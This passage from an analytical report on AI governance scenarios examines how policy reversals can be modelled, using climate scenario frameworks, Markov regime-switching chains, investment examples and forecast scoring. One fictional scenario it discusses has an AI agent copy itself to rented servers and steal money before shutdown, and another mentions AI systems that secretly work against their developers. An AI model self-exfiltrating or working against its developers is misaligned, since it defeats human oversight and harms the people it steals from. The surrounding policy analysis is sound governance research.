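Volatility can also be a separate axis. This suits a company deciding whether to hire permanent compliance staff, because it may care more about whether rules are stable than how strict they are. But volatility and strictness make a poor pair of axes. If mandatory testing has the top score of 2, a government can average 2 only by requiring it every year, so the corner for the strictest and most volatile worlds is empty. An author could pair volatility with the speed of AI progress, but then readers can't tell whether any rules are in force when a dangerous model appears. Keeping all three axes requires eight worlds instead of four.

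The easiest way to add reversals to end-state scenarios is a stress test. After finishing the set, the author picks a rule in each scenario and asks what would happen if it ended on a given date. *GCMagicc v1* (2026), which presents a fast tool for projecting climate impacts, includes a comparison of this kind. It covers countries' climate pledges as of June 30, 2026, in low and high versions, with and without American participation in the Paris Agreement. The weakness of a stress test is that it removes one rule and leaves everything else unchanged. A recession or war scare that made the United States leave an AI treaty would change much else too, and other countries would respond. The author should at least write down the cause of the reversal and the first response to it.

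### Borrowing from climate scenarios

A more thorough fix is to separate the background world from the policy. Climate researchers describe possible backgrounds in the shared socioeconomic pathways, which cover factors such as population, economic growth and technology but leave out climate policy. *A new scenario framework for climate change research* (Kriegler, Edmonds and colleagues, 2014) proposed adding climate policy as a separate layer that sets out its goals, its measures and the obstacles to implementing them. Researchers can then run the same background under several policies.

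Kriegler and colleagues decide where a policy belongs by asking whether governments would adopt it, at the same strictness, in a world without climate policy. For example, a renewable energy requirement that improves energy security belongs in the background, but if a government tightens it to reduce emissions, the extra strictness belongs in the policy layer. For AI, the test would be whether governments would adopt a policy even if nobody worried about dangerous models. American limits on selling chips to China would mostly pass this test because they also serve a wider rivalry, so they belong in the background. Testing models before release belongs in the policy layer. A scenario writer could write a few policy layers, such as steady testing, testing that ends in 2029, and testing that ends and returns, and reuse them with each background.

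Not every combination makes sense. As Kriegler and colleagues point out, a fragmented world of regional blocs can hardly have a global carbon market. Separation also works poorly for "Diplomacy", because little of its story would remain without agreements. It works better for "Plateau" and "Big AI", which depend more on technology and markets.

The example layers in the 2014 paper specify only when global cooperation starts (never, early, mid-term or late). To be used for AI, they should also specify when it ends. Kriegler and colleagues do suggest a "no new policy" layer, in which existing policies run until they expire and are not replaced. This would suit laws with an end date, such as the three-year preemption of state AI laws proposed in June 2026.

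Van Vuuren and colleagues build policy changes into their scenarios and name three of the seven for a change of path, such as "High-to-Low". In "High", governments roll back current climate policies, perhaps because of local opposition to wind farms or worries about jobs. "High-to-Low" has nearly the same emissions as "High" until mid-century, then cuts them to net zero by 2100. The modelers set "High" in a world of nationalism and regional conflict, but gave "High-to-Low" rapid growth and strong international institutions, which make a late change of course believable. Anyone writing AI scenarios should likewise check that the background could produce the reversal.

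After the initial rollback in "High", every major policy change in the climate set is toward stricter rules, and no scenario has governments cutting emissions sharply and then giving up. *Atmospheric Methane Removal as a Third Climate Intervention* (2026) uses a similar older scenario, which follows a very high emissions path until 2040 and then switches to drastic cuts. So climate practice offers a good way to represent a late start, but not a commitment that governments later abandon.

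The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors, uses scenarios of badly timed climate policy to study risks to the economy and banks. Its short-term scenarios (NGFS, 2025) include "Highway to Paris", an orderly transition, and "Sudden Wake-Up Call", in which governments delay for three years and then act too abruptly. When policy changes in 2027, world GDP falls by 1.2 percent and unemployment rises by 1.3 percentage points, compared with the baseline. In an AI version, governments could keep testing voluntary until a serious accident, then make it mandatory within weeks, before there were enough qualified testers.

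The long-term set includes a "Fragmented World" scenario, in which policy is delayed and uneven. In NGFS (2025), countries with net-zero targets get only 80 percent of the way there, while the others keep their current policies. The transition costs less than 1 percent of world GDP in 2050, compared with up to 1.6 percent in the more ambitious "Net Zero 2050" scenario, but these figures leave out the damage from warming. A planner who counted only what companies spend on complying with AI rules would likewise leave out the harm those rules are meant to prevent, and might prefer a world in which the rules collapse.

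### Where the comparison with climate fails

Climate policy takes a long time to affect the climate, so NGFS's *Conceptual note on short term climate scenarios* treats short-run physical damage as fixed, whatever governments do. AI policy can change people's exposure to a dangerous system within days, as happened in June 2026 when export controls took a model away from the public. An AI scenario that varies the rules therefore has to vary the near-term danger too.

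Who withdraws also matters more in AI governance than in climate policy. Carbon dioxide mixes through the atmosphere, so Van Vuuren and colleagues can ignore where it is emitted when they project the climate. An AI treaty could lose a dozen members that have no frontier developers and still cover every frontier model, but it would lose much of its purpose if the United States left.

Climate modelers also leave the effects of climate change on society out of the seven scenarios, partly because other researchers will add them later and would otherwise count them twice. Someone who copied this rule in an AI scenario would have to leave out accidents, which probably caused several of the policy changes of 2026. Finally, the climate scenarios run to 2100, so a president who abandons a policy for four years may barely affect the result, but four years is more than half of an AI scenario that covers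 six or seven.

### Morphological analysis

CFG built its set by morphological analysis, which lists every combination of settings and discards the contradictory ones. To include reversals, an author could give CFG's yes-or-no variable for a multilateral safety agreement four settings: never signed, signed and kept, signed and broken, and signed, broken and later restored.

Giving the agreement four settings instead of two doubles the number of combinations from 512 to 1,024, but the work grows by less. CFG began by checking small groups of settings, such as pairs, and discarded every combination that contained an inconsistent group. Nine yes-or-no variables have 144 pairs of settings to check, and the four-setting agreement raises that to 176, about a fifth more.

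Combinations that are consistent only while a treaty lasts are harder to handle. CFG ruled out worlds in which one developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors while America's lead over China is under a year, unless a multilateral agreement exists. If the agreement breaks down in 2030, such a world is consistent in 2029 but no longer consistent in 2031. The scenario's author therefore has to check consistency before and after the breakdown, and explain how the world gets from one condition to the other.

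An author should also record why they dropped each combination, because readers might otherwise assume it was impossible. For example, CFG left out worlds in which anyone can download a powerful model but nobody does great harm with it. It considered such worlds plausible but thought policymakers had more to learn from the harmful ones.

### A withdrawal in the "Diplomacy" world

In "Diplomacy", an AI agent called Nova copies itself to rented servers in late 2027, and the copies steal about $140,000 before its developer and the authorities shut them down. In early 2029 the American and Chinese leaders agree to stop their companies from releasing more capable models to the public. Both countries can still develop such models in private, because each fears that the other would get ahead. The story then splits into two endings.

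One of them, "Unstable Pause", includes a partial reversal. In July 2031 the head of the leading company urges a new US president to reconsider the deal. After weeks of consultation, the president lets the company run a limited number of its newest AI systems for twelve months on government-approved scientific projects, and China does the same within days. CFG's yes-or-no variable can't show this change because it counts only binding agreements among at least 20 countries or regions, so it is "no" both before and after.

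The timing of this reversal also needs correcting. Özcan and colleagues describe the president as "newly inaugurated", but there is no regular inauguration between January 2029 and January 2033. A writer could have the vice president take over in 2031 or move the reversal to 2033.

The other ending, "Licensed Utopia", is a better test of a full withdrawal because its treaty is much stronger. By late 2031 the United States, the EU, China and dozens of other countries have signed it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) enforces the safety standards, and licensed companies pay a 25 percent AI tax that the members share. Each year the members review the limit on how capable a model may be. The story stops in late 2032. Suppose a president who campaigned against the treaty takes office in January 2033 and withdraws the United States at once.

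A European government making plans in the autumn of 2032 would have to weigh these choices:

| Decision | If the treaty holds | If the United States withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| National team for testing models | Shrink it and rely on the IAEA | Keep it, because inspectors lose access to American developers |
| Income from the AI tax | Use it for permanent benefits | Use it for one-time spending, because American payments may stop |
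| Contracts for American AI services | Sign long contracts for a lower price | Pay more for a second supplier and the right to leave |
| Next vote on the capability limit | Decide on safety evidence alone | Agree in advance how to respond if American companies exceed the limit |
| Training doctors to use AI | Continue | Continue |

China's response would matter nearly as much as the American withdrawal. If China stayed, the treaty would still cover one of the two leading AI powers. If China left within days, as it does in the fictional "Unstable Pause", the remaining members would be inspecting mostly weaker developers. Such a quick response is plausible when each country fears falling behind, and it would mean that any preparations that take months have to start before the American election.

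If members had to give a year's notice before leaving, the European government could start expanding its testing team after the announcement and would have less reason to pay for a large one in advance. Özcan and colleagues don't specify a notice period, so anyone who adds a withdrawal to the scenario has to choose one.

If the United States withdrew in "Licensed Utopia", some protection would remain. By 2030, researchers in that scenario have published a reliable way to deal with AI systems that secretly work against their developers, and American companies could keep using it. In "Unstable Pause", researchers have no such method, so a full withdrawal would be much more dangerous. The same stress test therefore needs different consequences in the two endings.

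### Which reversals to keep

These repairs may produce too many scenarios. Combining CFG's ten endings with four possible histories for a treaty would give 40, whereas CFG aimed for at most ten to avoid overwhelming its readers. Convergence Analysis puts the usual limit for straightforward reasoning at around four to six variables.

The solution is to keep a reversal only if it would change a decision that the planner must make before knowing whether the reversal will happen. In the table, an American withdrawal meets this condition for the first four decisions but not for training doctors, so a health ministry concerned only with training could leave it out. The withdrawal of a small country with no frontier developer would probably change none of the five decisions. If withdrawals in January and June 2033 call for the same preparations, one scenario can cover both.

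The reversal also has to be likely enough to matter. Suppose keeping the testing team for a year costs €20 million, and being without one after a withdrawal would cost €200 million (both figures are invented). Keeping the team is worthwhile if the chance of withdrawal that year is above 20 ÷ 200, or 10 percent. The planner only needs to judge whether the risk is above that threshold. If a hostile candidate were close to winning the presidency, it would be hard to argue that the risk was lower, so the reversal should stay in the scenario. If the team cost €150 million, the threshold would be 75 percent and the planner could probably drop the reversal.

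Other scenario builders use similar rules. CFG gave a variation its own scenario only if changing that one variable would alter what the scenario meant for decisions. Climate modelers want scenarios to differ enough to produce distinguishable results in their models, and in the previous round they proposed a gap of 0.25 to 0.3 °C.

The rule's results depend on the reader, since a chip company and a finance ministry make different decisions. Authors who write for both should list the reversals they left out, with a sentence on why, so that readers can add back any that matter to their own decisions.

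## Modeling governance that switches between states

A planner who keeps a reversal in a scenario still has to judge how likely it is and when it could happen. A quantitative model needs these probabilities for every year it covers, because a government can withdraw a rule and later bring it back. A regime-switching model represents such changes as moves between a few distinct policy states, each move with a stated probability.

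Economists use the same tool to study growth and recession. Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, applied it to American output after the Second World War and concluded that shifts from growth to contraction are a recurring part of the business cycle. Hamilton assumed that economists can't observe which state the economy is in and must infer it from data. Outsiders studying AI policy face the same difficulty because they can't directly see how strictly officials apply the June 2026 order.

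### A chain with two states

The running example has three states, but two are enough to show the method. Call the US rules "binding" if developers must submit frontier models for government testing before release, and "non-binding" otherwise. Going by the legal text, the rules are non-binding at the end of 2026. Suppose binding rules have a 0.2 chance of ending in any year and, when there are none, a 0.3 chance of arriving or returning. (Both numbers are invented.)

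| This year | Binding next year | Non-binding next year |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Non-binding | 0.3 | 0.7 |

This is a Markov chain, meaning that next year's state depends only on this year's. The chance that binding rules end is *a*, and the chance that they return is *b*.

The first is the average length L of a spell of binding rules. Every spell lasts at least a year and then continues with probability 1 − a. Because the chain has no memory, a spell that continues has the same expected time remaining as a new one. So L = 1 + (1 − a)L, which gives L = 1/a. Binding spells average 1/0.2 = 5 years, and non-binding spells average 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 years.

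The second is the long-run share of time with binding rules, π. Over a long period, binding spells must end as often as they begin, so aπ = b(1 − π). This gives

π = b / (a + b) = 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

The third is the chance p of binding rules after n years. Rules are binding next year if they are binding now and last, or if they are absent now and return, so pₙ₊₁ = (1 − a)pₙ + b(1 − pₙ). Subtracting π from both sides shows that the gap between p and π shrinks by the factor 1 − a − b every year:

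pₙ = π + (p₀ − π)(1 − a − b)ⁿ.

Here the factor is 0.5, so the gap halves each year. From a non-binding start, the chance of binding rules after two years is 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.45. Adding the probabilities of the two possible paths gives the same answer. Binding rules can start in the first year and last through the second (0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24), or start in the second (0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21). After four years, at the end of 2030, the chance is 0.56.

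### What a smooth trend leaves out

Now suppose the rules are binding at the start.

| Years later | Chance that rules are binding | Chance that they have been binding throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 70% | 64% |
| 3 | 65% | 51% |
| 4 | 63% | 41% |
| 5 | 61% | 33% |

A smooth trend could match the middle column's gentle decline toward 60 percent almost exactly, but it would omit the interruptions. The chance of at least one interruption within five years is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. In 28 percent of histories, the rules are binding in the fifth year, but governments have ended and restored them at least once by then.

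The line is also an average of histories in which the rules are either fully binding or fully absent, so a value such as 61 percent binding doesn't describe the rules developers face in any of them.

The long-run share doesn't show volatility either. If a were 0.02 and b were 0.03, rules would still be binding 60 percent of the time, but binding spells would average 50 years and non-binding spells 33, and the chance of an interruption within five years would be only 10 percent. A modeler should report the average number of switches per year along with the share. That average is 0.24 in the original example, or about one switch every four years, and a tenth of that with the smaller chances.

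### Reversals at inaugurations

A constant 0.2 annual chance that binding rules end doesn't reflect when reversals tend to happen, because presidents usually withdraw their predecessors' orders soon after taking office. Suppose the rules begin on January 1, 2027. The constant rate gives a 36 percent chance that they end before 2029. If only a newly inaugurated president would withdraw them, the chance is zero until January 20, 2029.

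A fair comparison gives each inauguration a 59 percent chance of ending the rules, the same as four years at 20 percent a year (1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59). The last column of the table combines the two approaches.

| Chance that the rules have ended at least once by | 20% every year | 59% at each inauguration | 5% every year and 50% at each inauguration |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | 36% | 0% | 10% |
| February 2029 | 37% | 59% | 55% |
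| End of 2030 | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| End of 2032 | 74% | 59% | 63% |
| February 2033 | 74% | 83% | 82% |

All three versions give the same result at the end of 2030, but the choice between them matters a great deal for the years just before. Those years include 2027, when Lifland and colleagues expect AI to surpass the best human researchers. With the constant rate, the rules would disappear before 2029 in more than a third of simulations, even if the president who had accepted them was still in office and had no wish to end them.

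The inauguration-only version is too simple, because federal AI policy has also changed direction under a sitting president. The mixed version allows for this and is the best default for a rule that rests on an executive order. Its 50 percent figure combines the chance that the presidency changes party with the chance that the new president withdraws the rule. The chance of withdrawal should be much lower for a statute.

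A modeler could reasonably set b, the chance that rules arrive, higher for 2027 and 2028 than for the two years before, because a new Congress begins in January 2027 and some of the industry's leaders want legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a legal "speed limit" on AI systems that build their successors.

### Time in force and slow repair

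In a plain Markov chain, the chance of leaving a state doesn't depend on how long it has lasted, so a ten-year-old rule is as likely to end as one that began last year. Economists have questioned the same assumption about recessions. In *Business Cycle Turning Points, a New Coincident Index*, Kim and Nelson combined regime switching with tests for duration dependence, where the chance of leaving a state changes with the time already spent in it.

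For AI rules, a modeler can split the binding state by age. Suppose a rule has a 0.3 chance of ending in its first year, 0.2 in its second, 0.1 in its third and 0.05 in each year after that. It then has a 45 percent chance of lasting five years, compared with 33 percent at a constant 0.2. Its average life is more than 12 years, compared with 5 at the constant rate, but about half of these rules end within three years. The few that survive for decades pull the average up, so it is a poor guide for planning the first few years. A restored rule starts again in the first-year state, when it is most likely to end.

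Letting a rule's chance of ending fall with age makes sense if rules gain defenders over time. If old rules look safe only because the contested ones ended early, the modeler should instead give each rule a fixed chance of ending, either high or low.

Modeling hysteresis requires another state, because protection can return later than the rule itself. If the chances stay at 0.2 and 0.3, but a restored rule begins in a "rebuilding" state with a 0.5 chance each year of becoming fully effective, rules are still binding 60 percent of the time in the long run. They are fully effective only 43 percent of the time, and for the other 17 percent the law is in force while the testers are still learning their work. A two-state model would count those years as fully protected.

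### States that cannot be left

In a Markov chain, events that no later government can undo can be represented as absorbing states, which are states that can't be left. Good candidates are the public release of a dangerous model's weights and a permanent seizure of power by whoever controls a superintelligence. Even a popular statute or treaty is not absorbing, because a later government could repeal it or withdraw from it.

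Suppose the yearly chance of an irreversible disaster is 2 percent while rules are binding and 10 percent while they are not, and that rules otherwise switch at the original rates.

| Course of the rules over five years | Chance of an irreversible disaster |
|---|---|
| Always binding | 10% |
| Binding at the start, then free to switch | 18% |
| Non-binding at the start, then free to switch | 30% |
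| Never binding | 41% |

The long-run share is no longer useful here, because every history ends in the disaster if the model runs long enough. Better outputs are the chance of reaching the disaster by a given date and the average time until it happens. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025), which uses Markov chains to study how AI changes the risk of failure in a larger process, includes the average time among its suggested measures.

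If models become more dangerous each year, a year without rules is worse in 2031 than in 2027, and a modeler who recorded only the number of such years would miss this difference. If the risk in each year without rules were fixed at 10 percent, the timing would not matter.

### Investment in compliance

Companies respond to the chance of a reversal before any reversal happens. Take a developer that faces a binding rule in January 2028 and could set up its own testing team for $10 million. The team would save it $4 million in outside contractors in each year that the rule was in force, up to the end of 2032. There is a 50 percent chance that the next president withdraws the rule in January 2029, this time for good. (The figures are invented and ignore interest.)

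If the company builds the team now, it saves $4 million in 2028 and has an even chance of saving another $16 million, so its expected gain is 4 + 0.5 × 16 − 10 = $2 million. If it waits, it pays contractors in 2028 and builds the team only if the rule survives. Its expected gain is then 0.5 × (16 − 10) = $3 million, so waiting is better. Without the risk of withdrawal, building now would gain $10 million and waiting only $6 million. A possible reversal in 2029 can therefore leave a company with less testing experience in 2028, while the rule is fully in force.

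Research on climate policy supports this logic but also shows its limits. Colaneri, Frey and Köck (2024), in *Random carbon tax policy and investment into emission abatement technologies*, discuss earlier models in which the government announces on a known date whether a carbon price will continue. In those models, a power company deciding when to make one large, irreversible investment in carbon capture does best to wait for the announcement. *Modelling complex systems of heterogeneous agents to better design sustainability transitions policy* (2015) calls the same reluctance to commit to long-lived equipment a "chilling effect" of unclear policy.

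Colaneri and colleagues changed two of those assumptions. In their model, policy changes at a random date, and the company can invest a little at a time but pays extra for building quickly. In one experiment, the carbon tax starts high, can fall to zero and can later return, with each spell lasting four years on average. They compared this with a constant tax at the same average level. When rapid investment was expensive, average cumulative emissions after 15 years were 7.83 units under the reversible tax, 20 percent higher than the 6.52 units under the constant one.

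Expectations mattered about as much as the policy. Colaneri and colleagues also modeled a company that believed repeal was twice as likely as it was. Its emissions rose to 9.23, though the tax followed the same random process as before. In a related experiment, the tax started at zero and rose at a random date. Companies that expected the rise invested before it came, because catching up afterwards would have cost too much. A company that underestimated the chance of a rise invested less and emitted 40 percent more.

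Whether an AI developer has reason to wait for an election before investing depends on what it needs. A secure testing facility is closer to a single large investment, so the developer has good reason to delay it until after the election. But it can hire testers a few at a time, and it might start before a rule exists if it expects to need them and knows they will be scarce later.

Uncertainty can increase investment. Colaneri and colleagues also modeled a cautious company that assigns no probabilities and prepares for the most damaging tax it considers possible. Greater uncertainty made this company invest more. A developer that has watched officials take a competitor's model off the market might well plan this way. Whether uncertainty raises or lowers investment therefore depends on how companies make decisions, which nobody has measured for AI developers.

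There is less empirical evidence than theory. Colaneri and colleagues cite a study by Berestycki and others, who measured climate policy uncertainty from newspaper coverage and found that investment in carbon-intensive industries was substantially lower when uncertainty was high. That is an association, and investment in polluting industries isn't the same as investment in cleaning them up. The emissions figures above come from a model whose settings Colaneri and colleagues did not fit to any real power plant, so the figures show the direction of the effect, but their size can't be applied to AI.

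AI developers also have commercial reasons to invest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a market in which businesses that build on a developer's AI system bear costs when the system is unsafe, so the developer can charge them more for access to a safer one. If this holds in practice, a company would keep part of its safety work after a repeal. It would be most likely to cut the work that protects the public but not its customers.

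### Few AI models include reversible policy

No published quantitative model of AI's future seems to include a rule on frontier developers that can end and return at random. Existing models treat policy in several other ways.

| Model | How policy enters | Can policy reverse? |
|---|---|---|
| GATE | The user sets caps on training runs, hardware taxes or research subsidies | Not by chance |
| AI Futures Model | Forecasts assume no government slowdown; users can test limits on computing | Not by chance |
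| *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* | A regulator announces minimum safety levels before developers invest | No |
| *Both eyes open* | Regulators and companies change their behavior over time | Yes, but not through politics |
| Peterson | A successor government may be autocratic | One change of government; covers agencies' own use of AI |

*GATE* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, links investment in computing to the automation of work and then to economic growth. Epoch AI left rules that would restrict the automation of particular jobs, such as judges' and lawyers', for possible later versions. The basic version assumes a single planner who foresees the whole future, so a repeal could never surprise anyone. An optional extension lets investors be unsure how quickly AI will progress and revise their beliefs as they learn. A natural next step would be to let them be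 unsure about future policy too.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will automate coding and then AI research. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues said their forecasts describe the fastest technically feasible progress, because they found this more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are. They also began simulating the leading company's training run, which lets them estimate the effect of policies that reduce the computing available for AI development.

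A proposal from the same organization shows why it matters whether such a policy lasts. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies disclose how they use their computing power and shift most of it away from making models more capable. They roughly estimate that capping that work at 15 percent of computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They consider a year too short and want governments to use it to build a more durable policy. If a government lifted the cap early, companies could quickly move their chips back to research, so part of the delay might never happen.

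Game theorists have come closer to the switching model. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) treats regulation as a fixed floor that constrains a general-purpose developer and then the companies that adapt its technology. In *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), regulators' behavior can change, and they regulate effectively only if governments reward good work or if users base their trust on how effective the regulators are. *Both eyes open* (2023) uses a Markov chain whose states are combinations of regulators' and companies' behavior, and interprets its long-run distribution as the share of time spent in each state, as we did with π above. But that model has no elections or changes of leader, and its regulators change course because another strategy has been more successful. Peterson includes political turnover but not rules for developers.

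A modeler could fill the gap without building a new model of AI progress. The AI Futures Model already runs many simulations with different settings. The modeler could use a switching chain to generate a policy history for each run and limit computing only in the years when that history has binding rules. A more realistic but harder approach would let AI progress affect policy too, so that rapid progress in a simulation leads to more incidents and raises the chance of new rules.

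### Can a few years of data support the numbers?

The obvious objection is that nobody knows a or b. The United States has never had mandatory testing of frontier models, so its record contains no information about how quickly such a rule would end. The record also provides little evidence about b, the yearly chance of adoption. If b had been 0.3, there would still have been a 34 percent chance of no binding rule in the three years from 2024 to 2026. Even at 0.6, the chance would have been 6 percent. Economists have had trouble estimating this kind of model with far more data. When a later study extended Hamilton's series, the best-fitting values were no longer near the ones he had reported.

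The objection is correct about the data, but it applies equally to a model without reversals. A modeler who draws a smooth trend, or assumes that a law stays in place once passed, has set *a* to zero, and the record supports zero no better than it supports 0.2.

To estimate a, the modeler can borrow hazard rates from older American policies. The rate of 4 to 5 percent a year for federal programs is a reasonable start for a statute. For a contested executive order, the modeler could assume even odds of reversal over a hostile president's term, or about 16 percent a year. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* similarly recommends using "lookalike" distributions from comparable phenomena when data on AI are missing. A borrowed rate is reliable only to the extent that the older policies resemble AI policy, and AI may change politics faster than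 the subjects of the older studies did.

The table gives the modeled chance that binding rules are in force at the end of 2030, for a range of input values, assuming there are none at the end of 2026.

| Yearly chance that rules end | b = 0.1 | b = 0.3 | b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.05 | 32% | 70% | 87% |
| a = 0.2 | 25% | 56% | 71% |
| a = 0.4 | 19% | 43% | 56% |

The results run from 19 to 87 percent, so 56 percent is only an illustration. Better information about b would help most, because moving b across its range changes the answer by 46 points when a is 0.2, while moving a across its range changes it by less than 30 when b is 0.3. Unfortunately, the borrowed rates cover only how rules end. To estimate the chance that Congress or a president introduces one, the modeler must rely on judgments about pending bills and a few cases such as the return of SB 1047.

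When a rate is uncertain, the modeler should also run the model separately at each possible value and average the results, rather than average the values first and run it once. Suppose a is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.35. The chance of an interruption within five years is 23 percent at the lower rate and 88 percent at the higher one, for an average of 56 percent. A single run at the average rate of 0.2 gives 67 percent, which is too high.

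Many decisions don't need a precise rate. The developer considering a $10 million testing team should build it at once if the chance of withdrawal in 2029 is below 40 percent, and wait if it is higher. If every plausible estimate were between 10 and 30 percent, the company could act without settling on one. If the estimates ranged from 30 to 60 percent, the right choice would depend on which was correct, and the company might do better to hire a few testers now and leave the rest until after the election.

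## What forecasters expected before the reversals

Forecasting platforms could supply some of the probabilities that the policy record can't. People bet play money on Manifold and real money on Polymarket and Kalshi, while Metaculus combines forecasts without any betting. Each platform produces a number that is roughly the crowd's probability for an event. Before using these numbers, a scenario writer should know how accurate they were ahead of past reversals. But archived pages often preserve only the last value, which may date from after the outcome was known.

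### The veto of SB 1047

The California veto has the best record of forecasts. Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* had 35 traders. In a copy from September 20, 2024, nine days before the veto, they put the chance of a veto at 77 percent, of a signature at 17 percent, and of Newsom letting the bill become law without his signature at 6 percent. That implied a 23 percent chance of the bill becoming law. Two other questions listed on the same page put that chance at 26 and 23 percent, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because traders can see each other's prices.

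Forecasters had been less sure earlier. An undated online discussion, *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, began with the question of why the estimate was so high when California governors veto only about 15 percent of bills. One participant answered that the base rate hardly applied to a bill that Nancy Pelosi had publicly opposed, and put the chance of a veto at 80 percent. Another put it at 60 percent but had bet more heavily against the bill than that justified, as "an emotional hedge". Market prices can thus reflect motives other than belief, especially when there are few traders.

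Polymarket attracted more interest, with 519 traders and $554,000 in volume, according to Struct's *Will California pass SB 1047 AI safety bill* (2024). But the trades still displayed there are at 99.8 or 99.9 cents for "No", so they don't show what people expected before the veto.

### The revocation of the 2023 order

Metaculus' *Will the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024) opened on January 19, 2024, and drew 31 forecasters, who estimated the probability that someone would revoke or "materially amend" Biden's order before November 2028. The final forecast was 88.5 percent, but no value from before the November 2024 election seems to survive. Kalshi's *Will Trump take down or change Biden’s AI order* (2024) did not open until November 9, four days after the election. It covered any repeal or modification before May 1, 2025, and its archived page has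 no price.

Before the election, a good forecast had to combine two judgments. Let W mean that Trump wins and R that the order is revoked by May 2025. Then

P(R) = P(W) × P(R given W) + P(not W) × P(R given not W).

Suppose a forecaster gave Trump a 50 percent chance of winning and a 90 percent chance of keeping his pledge to revoke the order if he won, and thought that a Democratic president would not revoke it. The probability of revocation would then be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.45. A forecaster who published 45 percent could have understood AI policy very well but not known who would win the election. Once Trump won, that forecaster should have moved to 90 percent without learning anything new about AI.

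The wording of the question also affects the forecast. The Metaculus question counted amendments over almost five years, and a Democratic president might well have amended the order in that time. If a Democratic president had a 0.4 chance of doing so (an invented figure), the same forecaster should have put the probability for the Metaculus question at 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65.

Evidence for the 0.9 was public early. Improve the News' *Will Trump Rescind Biden's 2023 AI Safety Order?* lists Trump's promise of December 2, 2023 to cancel the order "on day one", more than seven months before the party platform repeated it. It also collects predictions of repeal from lawyers, analysts and journalists. Nearly all date from after the election, when the only open question was whether Trump would keep his promise, and a few date from after the revocation, so the list doesn't reliably show who predicted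 repeal early. The Markup's *Trump wants even looser AI guardrails* (2024) gave the main reason to believe the promise, which was that the order was "fairly easy to reverse".

One person on the list doubted that the new administration could eliminate the order "whole cloth". The administration did eliminate the order, but the doubt was partly justified because the testing agreements and much of the agencies' work continued.

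### The moratorium on state laws

At least four forecasting questions covered the 2025 moratorium, but none seems to have an available forecast from before the Senate's July 1 vote. The forecasts that are available, such as 3 percent on Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025), probably date from after the vote, so they can't be scored.

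The traders' comments are more useful. Manifold's *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?* (2025) had 61 traders, and those who bet against the moratorium relied heavily on the Byrd rule, which keeps provisions unrelated to the budget out of bills that can pass the Senate with a simple majority. One of them thought that passing the moratorium would effectively require ending the filibuster. But Axios (2025) reported that by June 23 the Senate's parliamentarian had approved a rewritten version, which made federal broadband grants depend on states' AI rules. The Senate removed the moratorium eight days later even though the Byrd rule no longer blocked it. Project Liberty's *The 99-1 vote that saved state AI laws* (2025) describes it as going "from likely to dead" within a few days. Traders who had bet "No" because of the Byrd rule won their bets even though their reason was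 wrong, and a score would not show that.

The questions also had different resolution criteria. Good Judgment Open counted a moratorium of any length, including one tied to federal money. Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025), which opened the day before the vote and drew 19 forecasters, required a moratorium of at least five years and the president's signature. The creator of Manifold's *10 year moratorium on any regulation on AI through Budget reconciliation bill?* (2025), which had 100 traders, ruled that a penalty of $500 million per state was too small to amount to a ban and that $40 billion might be enough. If the Senate had passed a three-year pause tied to grants, Good Judgment Open would have resolved "Yes" and Metaculus "No".

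### The delay of the EU's high-risk duties

No archived question about the delay turned up on any of the platforms. The EU questions found were about making rules. For example, the 55 forecasters on *When will the EU pass the AI Act?* (PhilippSchoenegger, 2021) ended with a median of May 30, 2024, nine days after the actual date. Whether the Act's duties would start on time mattered at least as much to companies as when it passed.

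Written forecasts fill some of the gap. In July 2025, executives of 46 European companies asked for a two-year pause of the EU AI Act, and a Commission spokesman replied that there would be "no stop the clock", according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk. A month later, *Time is ticking to stop the clock on the EU AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2025) described a delay of the high-risk duties as possible, with a decision expected no earlier than September. The Commission proposed the delay in November, so a forecaster who took the July denial as final would have been wrong within five months.

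After the proposal, the main doubt was whether lawmakers could pass the amendment before the old deadline, a question Taylor Wessing raised in *2026 the year AI grows up*. The Commission had wanted the duties to begin some months after it confirmed that the technical standards were ready, with the later dates only as a backstop. Roccia, in *A view from Brussels*, called this "clunky and uncertain", and lawmakers replaced it with fixed dates.

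### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score measures how far a probability was from what happened. For one yes-or-no event it is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely confident wrong one scores 1, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25. For several events, the score is the average of the individual scores.

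Besides the reversals that can be scored, the table includes three questions on new rules. Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* covers the return of state regulation. Metaculus' *Will the US or California require licenses to train large AI models* (2023) and RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* both had a deadline of the end of 2025.

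| Event | Date of forecast | Forecasters | Forecast | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsom vetoes SB 1047 (Manifold) | September 20, 2024 | 35 | 77% | Yes | 0.05 |
| 2023 order revoked or amended (Metaculus) | Final value | 31 | 88.5% | Yes | 0.01 |
| California passes an AI safety law in 2025 (Manifold) | June 2025 | 12 | 47% | Yes | 0.28 |
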